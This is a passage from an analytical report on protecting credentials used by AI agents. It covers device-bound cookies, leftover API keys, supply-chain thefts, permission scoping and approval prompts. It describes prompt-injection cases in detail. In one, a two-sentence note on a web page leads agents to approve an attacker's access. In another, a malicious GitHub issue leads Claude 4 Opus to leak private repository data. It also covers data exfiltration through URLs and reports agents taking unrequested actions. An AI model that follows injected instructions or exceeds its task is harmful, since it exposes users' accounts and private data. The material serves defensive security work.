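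A system can also limit what an agent reads on the rest of the computer. *TClone* (2026) describes a system that copies a user's running desktop so an agent can work on the copy. It records which files each application needs when a person uses it, and gives the agent's copy access only to those. A browser rarely needs SSH keys or cloud credentials, so the agent's copy of the browser normally can't read them. The copy would still need some of the browser's own data, which could include login cookies.

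Deleting a cookie removes it from one browser, but a copy elsewhere keeps working until the website ends the session. The agent's software should therefore log out through the website before it deletes the browser profile. Even that may not be enough if the cookie holds a self-contained token, because some websites only clear the cookie from the browser and keep accepting copies. After a suspected theft, logging out of all devices is safer, but the user then has to log in again on each one.

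Logging out also doesn't undo access that the agent has given to someone else. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked agents to summarize a web page or finish setting up a billing system. A two-sentence note on the page led them to approve another application's request for access to the account, or to register an attacker's address to receive the account's billing events. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in all 73 runs with such a note, and in none of the 92 runs with a harmless one.

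Hossen's test server did not require a password or any other confirmation at the approval step, so the rate could be lower on websites that do. But an approval like this remains in effect after the session ends, so someone cleaning up after an attack has to log out and also check the account's connected applications and notification addresses.

Encrypting a saved browser profile protects it if someone steals the file without the key. It doesn't protect against software that can request decryption. In Malla and Siby's tests, one such tool decrypted saved Chrome passwords for the agents. The browser also has to decrypt cookies to use them. According to Ackerman and colleagues, malware can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies, and no operating system can reliably prevent this with software alone.

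An expiry date on the saved profile has the same weakness as a broker's lease. If the service deletes the profile after a week but the website's cookie lasts 30 days, a stolen copy of the cookie keeps working for another 23 days. The service should log out of each website when it deletes the profile.

### Device-bound sessions

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) make a copied cookie useless after a few minutes. They tie a browser login to a private key, as DPoP does for access tokens.

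*Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Rubery's developer guide, gives an example in which a website sends a 30-day cookie after the user logs in and invites the browser to register a key. Chrome creates a key pair, keeps the private key in the computer's security chip and sends the website the public key. The website then replaces the 30-day cookie with one that lasts ten minutes.

When the short-lived cookie expires, Chrome holds the user's next request and contacts the website's renewal address. The website replies with a challenge, which Chrome signs with the private key. If the signature is valid, the website issues another ten-minute cookie and Chrome sends the original request. This happens automatically, so the user doesn't have to log in again every ten minutes.

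A thief can still use a stolen cookie until it expires, because the browser proves that it has the key only when it renews the cookie. DPoP, by contrast, requires a proof with every request. Shorter cookie lifetimes reduce the risk. The security service Report URI uses five minutes, according to Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials making stolen cookies useless*. Helme chose three minutes for a demonstration site because shorter lifetimes ran into limits on how often the security chip would sign, according to *Introducing dbsc.dev*.

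Websites also have to plan for failures. If the computer has no secure storage for keys, the login continues with ordinary cookies. If the renewal address is down or the chip is busy, Chrome falls back to a long-lived cookie where the website has kept one. Rubery advises websites to require the short-lived cookie for sensitive operations, because otherwise a thief could steal the long-lived cookie and bypass the protection.

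By late 2026, DBSC was common on Windows for Google accounts but rare elsewhere. Chrome has supported it on Windows since version 145 (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*). On 28 May 2026, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* announced that DBSC was on by default for business customers and available for personal accounts. Google reports a significant reduction in session theft but has published no figures.

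Chrome's support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) on Macs began with version 147 and is still incomplete. Google had placed Helme's Mac in a control group where the feature couldn't work (Helme, *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*). In Chrome's source code, DBSC is on by default only for Windows. Microsoft Edge is listed as supporting DBSC from version 147 in Delitz (2025), *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, a page updated in October 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has taken a negative position on DBSC, and Apple has announced no plans for Safari.

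Each website also has to add DBSC to its own login system. Report URI had turned it on for 10% of its users when Helme described the Mac release. The bookkeeper's suppliers probably haven't added it, in which case anyone who copies their cookies can still use them.

DBSC would not have stopped the Comet attack, because the agent was using the real browser on the user's own computer. It may also do little for agents in remote browsers, since many of those run on Linux, where Chrome leaves the feature off by default. If a remote browser service did support DBSC, an agent that moved a saved profile to another machine would have to log in again once the short-lived cookie expired, because the new machine wouldn't have the private key.

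## What happens when reusable secrets remain within reach?

A leftover session cookie eventually expires, but many API keys work until someone deletes them. Suppose the bookkeeper's company installs a broker in December, when its agent has been using LEDGER_KEY since the spring. Copying the key into the broker's vault doesn't remove it from anywhere else.

### Where copies survive

| Place | How the key got there |
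|---|---|
| Environment variable | Someone set it before the company had a broker |
| Configuration file | A tool's setup guide told the user to put it there |
| Git settings and history | The repository's saved address contains a token, or someone committed a file with a key and later deleted it |
| Shell history | A person typed the key as part of a command |
| Chat history | The user pasted the key to get the agent started |
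| Agent memory | The agent saved the key for later tasks |
| Logs and support tickets | A script printed a failed request |
| Generated code | The agent wrote the key into a script |

Agents can also spread a key that people left in the code. In the podcast episode *Secrets Management for AI Agents* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), Dwayne McDaniel and host Viktor Farcic explain that coding agents follow the patterns they find. If a project already has keys in its source files, an agent will probably add the next one the same way.

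McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells software for finding leaked secrets. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 3.2% of public code changes co-written by Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. The 3.2% looks too high for a full-year figure, because the report's highest monthly rate, in August, was 31 secrets per 1,000 changes, or at most 3.1% of changes. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people working alone.

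Secrets also leak through agents' working folders. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that users of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, had made public. One was a token that gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation.

### How one old key gets around the broker

The company's broker blocks changes to suppliers' bank details and logs every request. But in April the agent wrote a script that contains LEDGER_KEY, and the script is still in a shared folder. An attacker who finds the script can send the key to the accounting service from any computer, and the service will accept it because the broker uses the same key. The attacker can then change the bank details without leaving a record in the broker's log.

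Hartman's list of threats to CB4A includes a manipulated agent finding a key in the environment, configuration file or memory of another program on the same computer. Blocking direct connections from the sandbox stops the agent from using that key itself, but doesn't stop a thief who receives a copy.

The company should therefore create a new key for the broker and delete the old one at the accounting service. Deleting the old key disables every copy of it, including those nobody has found. Moving an old key into a vault is much less useful. Darin Pope, another host of the podcast, points out that a password stored six years ago and never changed has probably leaked by now.

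Companies often put off deleting a key because doing so can break a forgotten program that still depends on it. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. It attributes this to companies having copied keys into build systems, packaged software and several teams' projects, which makes it difficult to replace every copy without an outage.

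### How common are leftover keys?

Many MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools, need a key for the service behind them. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took keys from command-line arguments or environment variables. These keys often came from a configuration file that the agent's application kept on the user's computer.

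The security company Astrix conducted the survey of 5,205 MCP servers that Ganesan cites, in which 53% used static keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. According to Skverer's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025), the researchers downloaded each project's README, the file that explains how to set it up, and had a language model classify it. The model labeled 88% of the servers as needing credentials but couldn't identify the type for 26.4%.

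About 30% of the 5,205 projects were not real MCP servers, so the percentages probably describe around 3,700. The researchers didn't examine the servers' code, and their search favored popular projects. Skverer also warns that the 88% figure is likely inaccurate, because a README can mention credentials that the server doesn't need. The gap between static keys and OAuth is more convincing, because static keys are six times as common and would still outnumber OAuth even if every server with an unidentified authentication method used it.

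In the model's results, 79% of the servers that use API keys take them from environment variables. Astrix released a tool that fetches the key from a vault when the server starts and puts it in an environment variable. This removes the copy in the configuration file, but other code may still be able to read the variable, so Astrix's claim that no exposed secrets remain on the machine is too strong.

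GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it tested them. The others may have been expired, fake, or real keys that GitGuardian couldn't test. The count doesn't show what share of MCP users leak keys. It also leaves out private projects, which may contain secrets more often, since GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored and 5.6% of the public ones.

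### The Nx "s1ngularity" theft

In August 2025, attackers used a stolen key belonging to Nx, a tool for building software, to collect thousands more keys. Developers install Nx about six million times a week. Strumpflohner describes the attack for Nx in *S1ngularity* (2025).

An attacker proposed a change to Nx's code and put commands in the proposal's title. An automated check inserted the title into its own command, so Nx's build system ran the attacker's commands. The attacker used them to steal the check's GitHub token, which could change the repository as well as read it. With the token, the attacker created a branch containing a malicious script and started the publishing job there. The script then read the token for publishing to npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and sent it out.

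On 26 August the attacker published malicious versions of Nx, which stayed on npm for four hours. When a developer installed one, it searched the computer for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and API keys, and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository.

GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counted 2,349 different credentials in 1,079 of these repositories. It estimates the number of infected machines by counting each repository as one machine. About half the credentials still worked when GitGuardian tested them. On 28 August, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets.

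The malware also prompted AI tools on the infected computers, including Claude and Gemini, to list files that might contain secrets. It tried this on 366 systems, and the list appeared on 95 of them. GitGuardian found that some tools had explicitly refused, though others may have failed for ordinary reasons. The refusals gave limited protection because the malware also ran its own search.

A broker would have stopped some of these steps:

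| Step | What would have stopped it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The build system runs commands from a title | Nothing in a broker | The commands can use whatever access the job has |
| The commands change the repository | A read-only token | A short-lived token with write access would still work during the job |
| The script copies the npm token | Keeping the token outside the job | The script could ask the broker to publish for it |
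| The attacker publishes from another computer | A token tied to its holder, or no stored token | The attacker could publish from inside the job |
| The packages collect developers' keys | Having no reusable keys on the computer | Any key the developer hasn't moved to the broker |
| The attackers open private repositories later | Tokens that expire within an hour | Misuse during that hour |

Ganesan expects the Agent Authenticator to block this theft because developers' computers would have no credentials on disk. That would be true only if developers had moved every credential to the authenticator and deleted the old copies.

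Nx no longer stores an npm token. It uses trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a particular project's build system after checking a signed statement of the publishing job's identity. A person also has to approve each release with a second factor. Without that approval, an attacker who took over the job could use its identity to publish.

### The Shai-Hulud worm

The Shai-Hulud worm used its victims' stolen npm tokens to spread through their packages. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* describes how the attackers also used GitHub's automated jobs to send secrets from victims' repositories to an outside website. The attackers made private repositories public and added "-migration" to the repository names.

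Keeping publishing tokens off developers' computers would have prevented the worm from copying them. But the worm ran on those computers, so it could have used a broker to publish the infected packages. As with Nx, preventing that requires a person to approve each release.

GitGuardian analyzed the data stolen from 6,943 machines in a second wave that began on 24 November 2025. The data contained 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build output and tool caches. Someone who removed LEDGER_KEY from its environment variable could easily miss the other copies.

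All of these machines had installed an infected package, and 59% were automated build machines, so they aren't a random sample. The worm didn't search agents' memory folders, so GitGuardian thinks the real number of secrets per machine is higher.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Its owner sets up an alert that goes off if anyone uses the credential. GitGuardian, which calls these decoys honeytokens, recommends putting them in private repositories.

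Malware that collects every key it finds will also take a canary, a decoy key that triggers an alert when someone tries to use it. From the alert, the company learns that someone has searched the computer or repository where the canary was stored, and can replace the real keys there. But the alert may come too late or not at all, because the attacker might use a real key first or never try the canary.

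Hartman also puts canaries in the broker's vault, even in the smallest version of CB4A. The vault can raise an alarm as soon as something reads a canary, before anyone tries to use it at a service. CB4A then ends the session that read it. This wouldn't catch an attacker who takes only the key an agent normally uses.

### LiteLLM and the March 2026 theft

Hartman's main example of the danger of storing many keys together is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. Companies give it their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI providers, and their programs send requests through it. It therefore does much of what a broker's proxy does.

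The March attack began when attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran before each release. As Dholakia and Jaff explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy to a specific version, and all its build steps shared one environment. That environment contained the long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM, so the scanner could read them.

The attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. The malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The files it read included shell histories and saved database passwords (Willison, 2026). In version 1.82.8, the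 malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

Estimates of the damage differ:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Hartman, March | More than 300 GB of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities |
| BleepingComputer, March | About 500,000 thefts of data, many of them duplicates |
| Hudson Rock, August | A 153 GB archive of 433,909 files, with data from 2,488 corporate domains |

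LiteLLM's notice has no total to check these figures against. BleepingComputer got its number from unnamed sources and couldn't confirm it. Hartman's 500,000 "identities" are probably the same 500,000 thefts, counted as if each had a different victim.

Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) is the best evidence available because the company analyzed the files directly. It linked 118,829 records from automated build machines to the 2,488 domains. The average of 48 records per domain fits the reports of many duplicates. Hudson Rock couldn't link many other files to any company, so the number of victims may be higher. It sells access to this kind of data. CyberInsider's *LiteLLM breach data shows supply chain attack impacted 2,488 firms* (2026) describes the archive as "allegedly stolen".

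The March attack is a weaker argument against central storage than Hartman suggests. The malware took whatever keys it found on any machine that installed the package, and most of the data Hudson Rock could trace came from build machines. LiteLLM's hosted service and the official packaged version of its gateway weren't affected. Much of the damage therefore came from the scattered keys that a broker is supposed to replace.

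### The April attack on LiteLLM's stored keys

An attack the following month did target the gateway's own store. LiteLLM checks a key in each incoming request before forwarding it. Dholakia and Jaffer report in *Security Update* (2026) that an attacker without a valid key could reach the database during this check by sending a specially written one. This SQL injection was possible because LiteLLM had put the caller's text directly into a database query, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

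LiteLLM released a fix for the flaw on 19 April. Attackers first tried to exploit it about 36 hours after its publication in a global vulnerability database, according to Clark's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), an analysis for the security company Sysdig. Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) quotes Sysdig's finding that they targeted three tables, which held the keys LiteLLM gives its users, the keys for AI providers, and the gateway's environment settings. In SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* (2026), Clark describes the March theft as opportunistic and this one as aimed at specific data.

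Other central stores have had similar problems. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024, it disclosed unauthorized access to secrets that customers had stored for their applications and advised those affected to replace them. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw at Smithery, which hosts MCP servers. The flaw exposed a token with too many permissions, which an attacker could have used to run code on more than 3,000 servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers.

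### Limiting the damage from a break-in

LiteLLM's check on incoming requests could reach the database that held the provider keys, so a mistake in the check exposed them. CB4A separates the policy service from the vault, which would prevent this. After the March attack, LiteLLM began moving its tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments for the same reason.

Hartman recommends protecting the vault with a hardware security module, a device that uses encryption keys without releasing them. Someone who copies the vault's files can't decrypt them without the module. But the broker has to decrypt an API key to send it, so an attacker who controls the delivery service can also use the module to decrypt API keys.

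CB4A's delivery service wipes each stored credential from memory after use, so an attacker who reads its memory once gets only the credentials in use at that moment. An attacker who keeps access for a day can collect every credential the broker uses that day. Hartman accepts that some exposure is unavoidable and recommends restricting the service's outbound connections, which would make it harder to send stolen keys out.

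If a broker stores no long-lived keys, an attacker who breaks into it can't steal any. After the March attack, LiteLLM began switching to trusted publishing, as Nx had done. Trusted publishing replaces a stored upload token with a short-lived one issued for each release. Short-lived credentials work only where the target service supports them, and the bookkeeper's accounting service may offer only long-lived keys.

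### One vault or many copies?

Suppose a company has 50 keys, each on ten computers, and each computer has a 1% chance of infection in a year. If infections are independent, the chance that a given key leaks is:

```
1 - 0.99^10 = 9.6%
```

The company would lose about five keys a year on average. If it kept all 50 only in a broker with a 9.6% chance of a break-in each year, the average loss would be the same, but a break-in would expose all 50 at once. With a 2% chance, the company would lose one key a year on average. These percentages are invented, and they don't account for a malicious package infecting many computers together. In this example, though, the broker can be almost ten times as likely as an ordinary computer to suffer a break-in before the average loss is worse.

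Central storage also makes recovery easier, because after a break-in at the broker the company has a list of the keys to replace. Hudson Rock found working passwords and cloud keys in the LiteLLM data with nothing to identify the companies that owned them, so nobody could warn those companies.

The advantage depends on deleting the old copies of the key. If the bookkeeper's company leaves LEDGER_KEY in eight places and also puts it in a vault, an attacker has nine places to look. A company that runs its own broker has to install security fixes quickly, since the attackers in April needed only a day and a half. Paying a provider to run the broker avoids that work, but a single break-in at the provider could expose many customers' keys. Hartman would require the provider to keep each customer's vault and policy service separate.

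## What can an agent still do wrong with a secret it never sees?

Suppose the bookkeeper's company has deleted every copy of its old accounting key, and only the broker can use the new key. An attacker now has no key to steal, but can still trick the agent into making any request the broker's rules allow.

### The GitHub MCP case

In May 2025, two researchers showed how much data can leak without anyone stealing a credential. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes how they connected Claude Desktop to a demonstration GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account had one public repository, which held a Pac-Man game, and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted one claiming that the project's author deserved more recognition and asking for a new chapter, to be written after reading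 the README files in all the author's repositories.

They then played the user and asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, read the malicious issue and opened the private repositories. It put what it found in a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

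The token never leaked. Every request to GitHub was for something the token allowed, so a broker that hid the token would have forwarded them all. Ganesan traces the leak of private files to one token that covered every repository the user could reach. If the token had covered only the public repository, GitHub would have refused to return those files.

The attack depends on three conditions that Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls a "lethal trifecta": the agent can read private data, it reads malicious instructions, and it can send data out. Removing any one of these stops the attack. Invariant Labs suggests a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Software compares the repository in each tool call with those in earlier calls and stops the agent if they differ. The rule would have stopped this attack, but it prevents legitimate work across two repositories, and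 it doesn't stop an attacker from misusing the repository the agent is using.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone by changing its server, but GitHub has since made the attack harder. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan tool calls involving public repositories for leaked secrets. The scan can catch an API key, but it wouldn't have recognized a salary or a travel plan. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced a lockdown mode, which hides issues and comments in public repositories unless the people who wrote them have permission to change the code. This would have hidden the malicious issue, but also every genuine bug report from the public.

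The safeguard also mishandled credentials. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), when several people shared one server, the server used the first user's credentials to run lockdown mode's lookups for all of them.

### How much does hiding the key reduce each risk?

The ratings by Kenney and colleagues show the same gap between stealing a key and misusing it:

| Threat | Score without a vault | Score with a vault |
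|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets the key sent to another site | 20 | 4 |
| An attacker finds the key where the agent runs | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Text the agent reads changes what it does | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

Each score is a threat's likelihood multiplied by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. With whole numbers, 20 can only be 4 times 5, and 15 can only be 3 times 5. A vault therefore probably lowers just one of the two factors for an over-privileged connection, from 4 to 3. The scores are only the authors' judgments, but the GitHub case supports their ranking of the threats.

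### Narrower accounts and stricter rules

Kenney and colleagues recommend using separate accounts for reading and writing, and using each user's own login instead of a shared administrator token. Users of GitHub's MCP server can also choose which tools to turn on. GitHub's example configuration turns on only two, for reading files and issues, so an agent limited to those tools couldn't have opened the pull request.

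A proxy can narrow access further with rules on a request's method and path, as in the Vercel example. These rules can't separate a good payment from a bad one, because both go to the same address. The supplier, amount and account number are in the request's body, so the proxy has to check that too. A rule for the bookkeeper's agent might look like this:

```
allow POST /payments if
    body.account is in approved_accounts[body.supplier]
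    and body.amount = amount on invoice body.invoice
    and payments_today < 20
```

Restricting payments to a list of approved accounts blocks a payment to an attacker's new account, provided the agent can't edit the list. It doesn't block a second payment of the same invoice, because no rule prohibits it.

Fixed rules also can't account for what the user wants at the time. Under a rule that caps payments at $500, an agent asked to pay $100 could pay $499. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) finds that many of the systems in a survey of 39 papers check whether an action is permitted, but not whether the user intended it at that moment.

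Agents can go beyond their task even without an attacker. In a benchmark of 500 harmless scenarios described by Rashidi, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorized to do.

### Authorizing a task instead of a type of action

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving an agent's permissions from the user's request. In its main example, a user tells an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. Under OAuth, Chase would give the agent permission to make transfers in general, whereas under PAuth, the paper's proposed system, Chase would accept only the transfer that the request implies.

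The user signs the text of the request so that the agent can't change it, and both banks receive a copy. Each bank has a language model translate the text into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the parts that determine the calls the bank should expect. Chase's version would look roughly like this:

```
let balance = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", balance / 4)
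```

Chase doesn't know the Citi balance and can't trust the agent to report it. Citi therefore signs its reply, which ties the figure to the call that produced it, and the agent attaches the signed reply to its transfer request. If the balance is $1,200, Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is more than $1,000, divides it by four, and accepts a transfer of $300 to Citi. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that exact transfer.

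The banks' models read only the signed request and descriptions of the available tools, so a malicious web page can't reach them.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 calls that the tasks didn't justify, such as payments to the wrong recipient or purchases that skipped a budget check, and PAuth stopped all of them. With the tasks' original wording, PAuth completed 71 and asked the user for approval in the other 29. After the researchers reworded the unclear tasks, it completed all 100 without asking.

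The result is good evidence that the checks work when the model translates the request correctly, because everything after the translation is ordinary code. It is weaker evidence about everyday use, because the researchers wrote the bad calls themselves and most of the tasks were clearer than a hurried message to an agent.

The bookkeeper's request to "pay invoice 1042" is a harder case, because the account number comes from the invoice and an attacker may have written it. PAuth treats a value that a model has to extract from a document as unpredictable, so the bank would ask the bookkeeper to approve the payment. The agent could avoid this extra approval by adding the account number, highlighted, to the request before the bookkeeper signs it. Either way, the bookkeeper has to notice if the number is wrong.

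PAuth also requires each service to run a language model and to see the whole request, including the parts that concern other companies. The model cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task on average. For services that don't adopt PAuth, a company could run the checks in its own proxy, such as a credential broker, which would hold the OAuth tokens.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a related check between an agent and its tools. The check derives limits from the user's current request, hides tools the request doesn't need, and compares each call with the limits. These limits can only narrow the agent's existing permissions, so a misread request can't give the agent more access than it already had.

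### How Chrome checks its agent's actions

Rules for a browser agent are harder to write, because a click doesn't include an amount or a recipient. According to Parker, Google limits where Chrome's agent can act and has another model review each step.

For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins. The agent can read all of these, but can click and type on only some. Chrome's design withholds everything else from the model, including unrelated content embedded in a relevant page. If the bookkeeper asks for a supplier's invoices, the agent shouldn't be able to open the company's bank account, even though the browser is signed in there. The gating function doesn't read web content, so text on a page can't directly cause it to add an origin.

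The version Parker described in December 2025 was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent could act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) still describes limits on the agent's sites but doesn't mention the separate list for reading.

The reviewing model, called the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action based on whether it serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the page, which protects it from injected text. After a rejection, the agent has to plan again, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

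These checks protect least when the task involves both a private site and a public one. If the user asks the agent to read an email and then fill in a public form, both sites are relevant, and the agent can still copy too much from the email into the form. The critic may reject the action, but it has little information about what either page contains. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives figures on how many attacks the critic stops.

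### Data can leave through a permitted host

The private data in the GitHub case was sent out through a host that the agent needed for its work. A list of permitted hosts would have included GitHub, and a host name doesn't show whether a request writes to a private or public repository. Cloud storage, shared documents and online forms have the same problem, because the attacker can have an account on the same host.

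An agent can also send data by opening a page, as Comet did with the stolen password. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address of every page someone requests, and commonly logs it. If the agent opens `news.example.com/?q=salary-82000`, the site's owner can read the salary in the log. The user may not notice the request if it loads an image or a link preview in the background.

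AiNews reports that OpenAI doesn't consider a list of trusted sites sufficient, because many reputable sites redirect visitors to other addresses. An attacker could use such a redirect to send data through a trusted site to another server. A proxy that checks every redirect can prevent this, but it would still allow the pull request on GitHub.

Chrome lets its model write only known, public web addresses, which should exclude an address containing someone's salary. OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard checks outgoing requests for information from the conversation. When it finds some, OpenAI either shows the user what the agent would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Companies can also use Chrome's data-loss rules to stop transfers of personal or financial data. Like filters for leaked keys, such filters can miss data that the agent has paraphrased or encoded.

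Dividing the work between agents is more reliable. An agent that reads suppliers' documents as well as the company's accounts shouldn't be able to write anywhere that outsiders can read. If someone needs to publish a summary, a separate agent without access to the accounts can do it after a person has checked the text.

### Approving access or approving an action

Hartman sorts requests to a broker into three tiers:

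| Tier | Requests | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, authorized in advance and normal for this agent | Automatic |
| 2 | Moderate risk or unusual | A person responds to a notification, and the broker refuses after five minutes by default |
| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person also confirms with a passkey or security key |

CB4A sends each request to someone who knows the agent or the service, such as the finance team for billing. The tiers still depend on the policy service detecting risky requests, and a manipulated agent may word its requests to qualify for automatic approval.

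In CB4A, the person approves access to a service, and that approval may cover many later actions. With a minted token, the agent can make any request within the token's scope until the token expires. Approving 1Password's prompt likewise covers signing in but not what the agent does afterwards. If the bookkeeper approves a login at 9:00 and the agent changes the delivery address at 9:05, nobody has approved the new address.

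Chrome has separate prompts for signing in and for consequential actions such as payments and messages. Parker writes that the agent "will try to" pause before consequential actions, so the pause isn't guaranteed. Ganesan's proposed authenticator is stricter because each approval is valid for exactly one action.

### What does the approver need to see?

Even a request to approve a single action can leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the bookkeeper's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent put the full details of every invoice in a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to email the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file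 name looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse.

The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
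| The tool call, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the prompt included the user's restriction, word for word, and the fact that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of organizing them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

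Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They may have been more alert than an office worker would be, since half the requests they saw were harmful.

Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked forbidden actions without asking anyone. With one agent, it reduced harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. The agents used small models, and the software had a complete record of their actions, which a real company may not have. Still, where a system can recognize a forbidden action, blocking it seems safer than asking a person.

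### The case for fewer prompts

People pay less attention to permission prompts as they see more of them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the coding agent's prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe.

Hyrax describes a more convincing test, in which testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in the result because its product uses the classifier, but the gap is very large.

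Too many approval prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

A broker shouldn't create a permanent rule just because someone always clicks "allow." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of trust.

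Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful with those that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant as it attempted 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

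People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of participants allowed. Excluding that call, the share falls to 32%. In a second group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the participants. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but the participants allowed 46% of them.

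A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then allowed 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited part of this group later, and its members saw prompts only where their own rules called for them, which makes comparison with the other groups less reliable. But the second group shows that detecting a suspicious action helps little if the system then asks someone who approves it.

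### When a prompt is worth the interruption

There is still a case for asking a person to approve an agent's actions, especially those that can't be undone. Anthropic's classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands in the test. A person may also know something that isn't recorded in any system, such as a supplier's phone call last week about a new bank account. Kenney and colleagues would require approval for transfers, deletions, publication outside the company, changes to permissions, bulk exports, changes to live systems and expensive calls.

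Hartman's remedies for approver fatigue include limiting how many requests an agent can make, forcing a pause after a run of approvals, and occasionally making a harmless request look suspicious to test whether the approver is paying attention. Hartman accepts that technical controls can't fully solve the problem.

People seem to examine a whole plan more closely than a single command. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. Users may have rejected some of the plans because they wanted a different approach, but the rejections still show that users read the plans.

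The bookkeeper's agent could therefore read and match invoices without asking. The broker would block the agent from changing bank details, and an employee would make those changes after calling the supplier on a number already on file. Before each batch of payments, the bookkeeper would see one list of every supplier, amount and account number, with any account the company had never paid before at the top.
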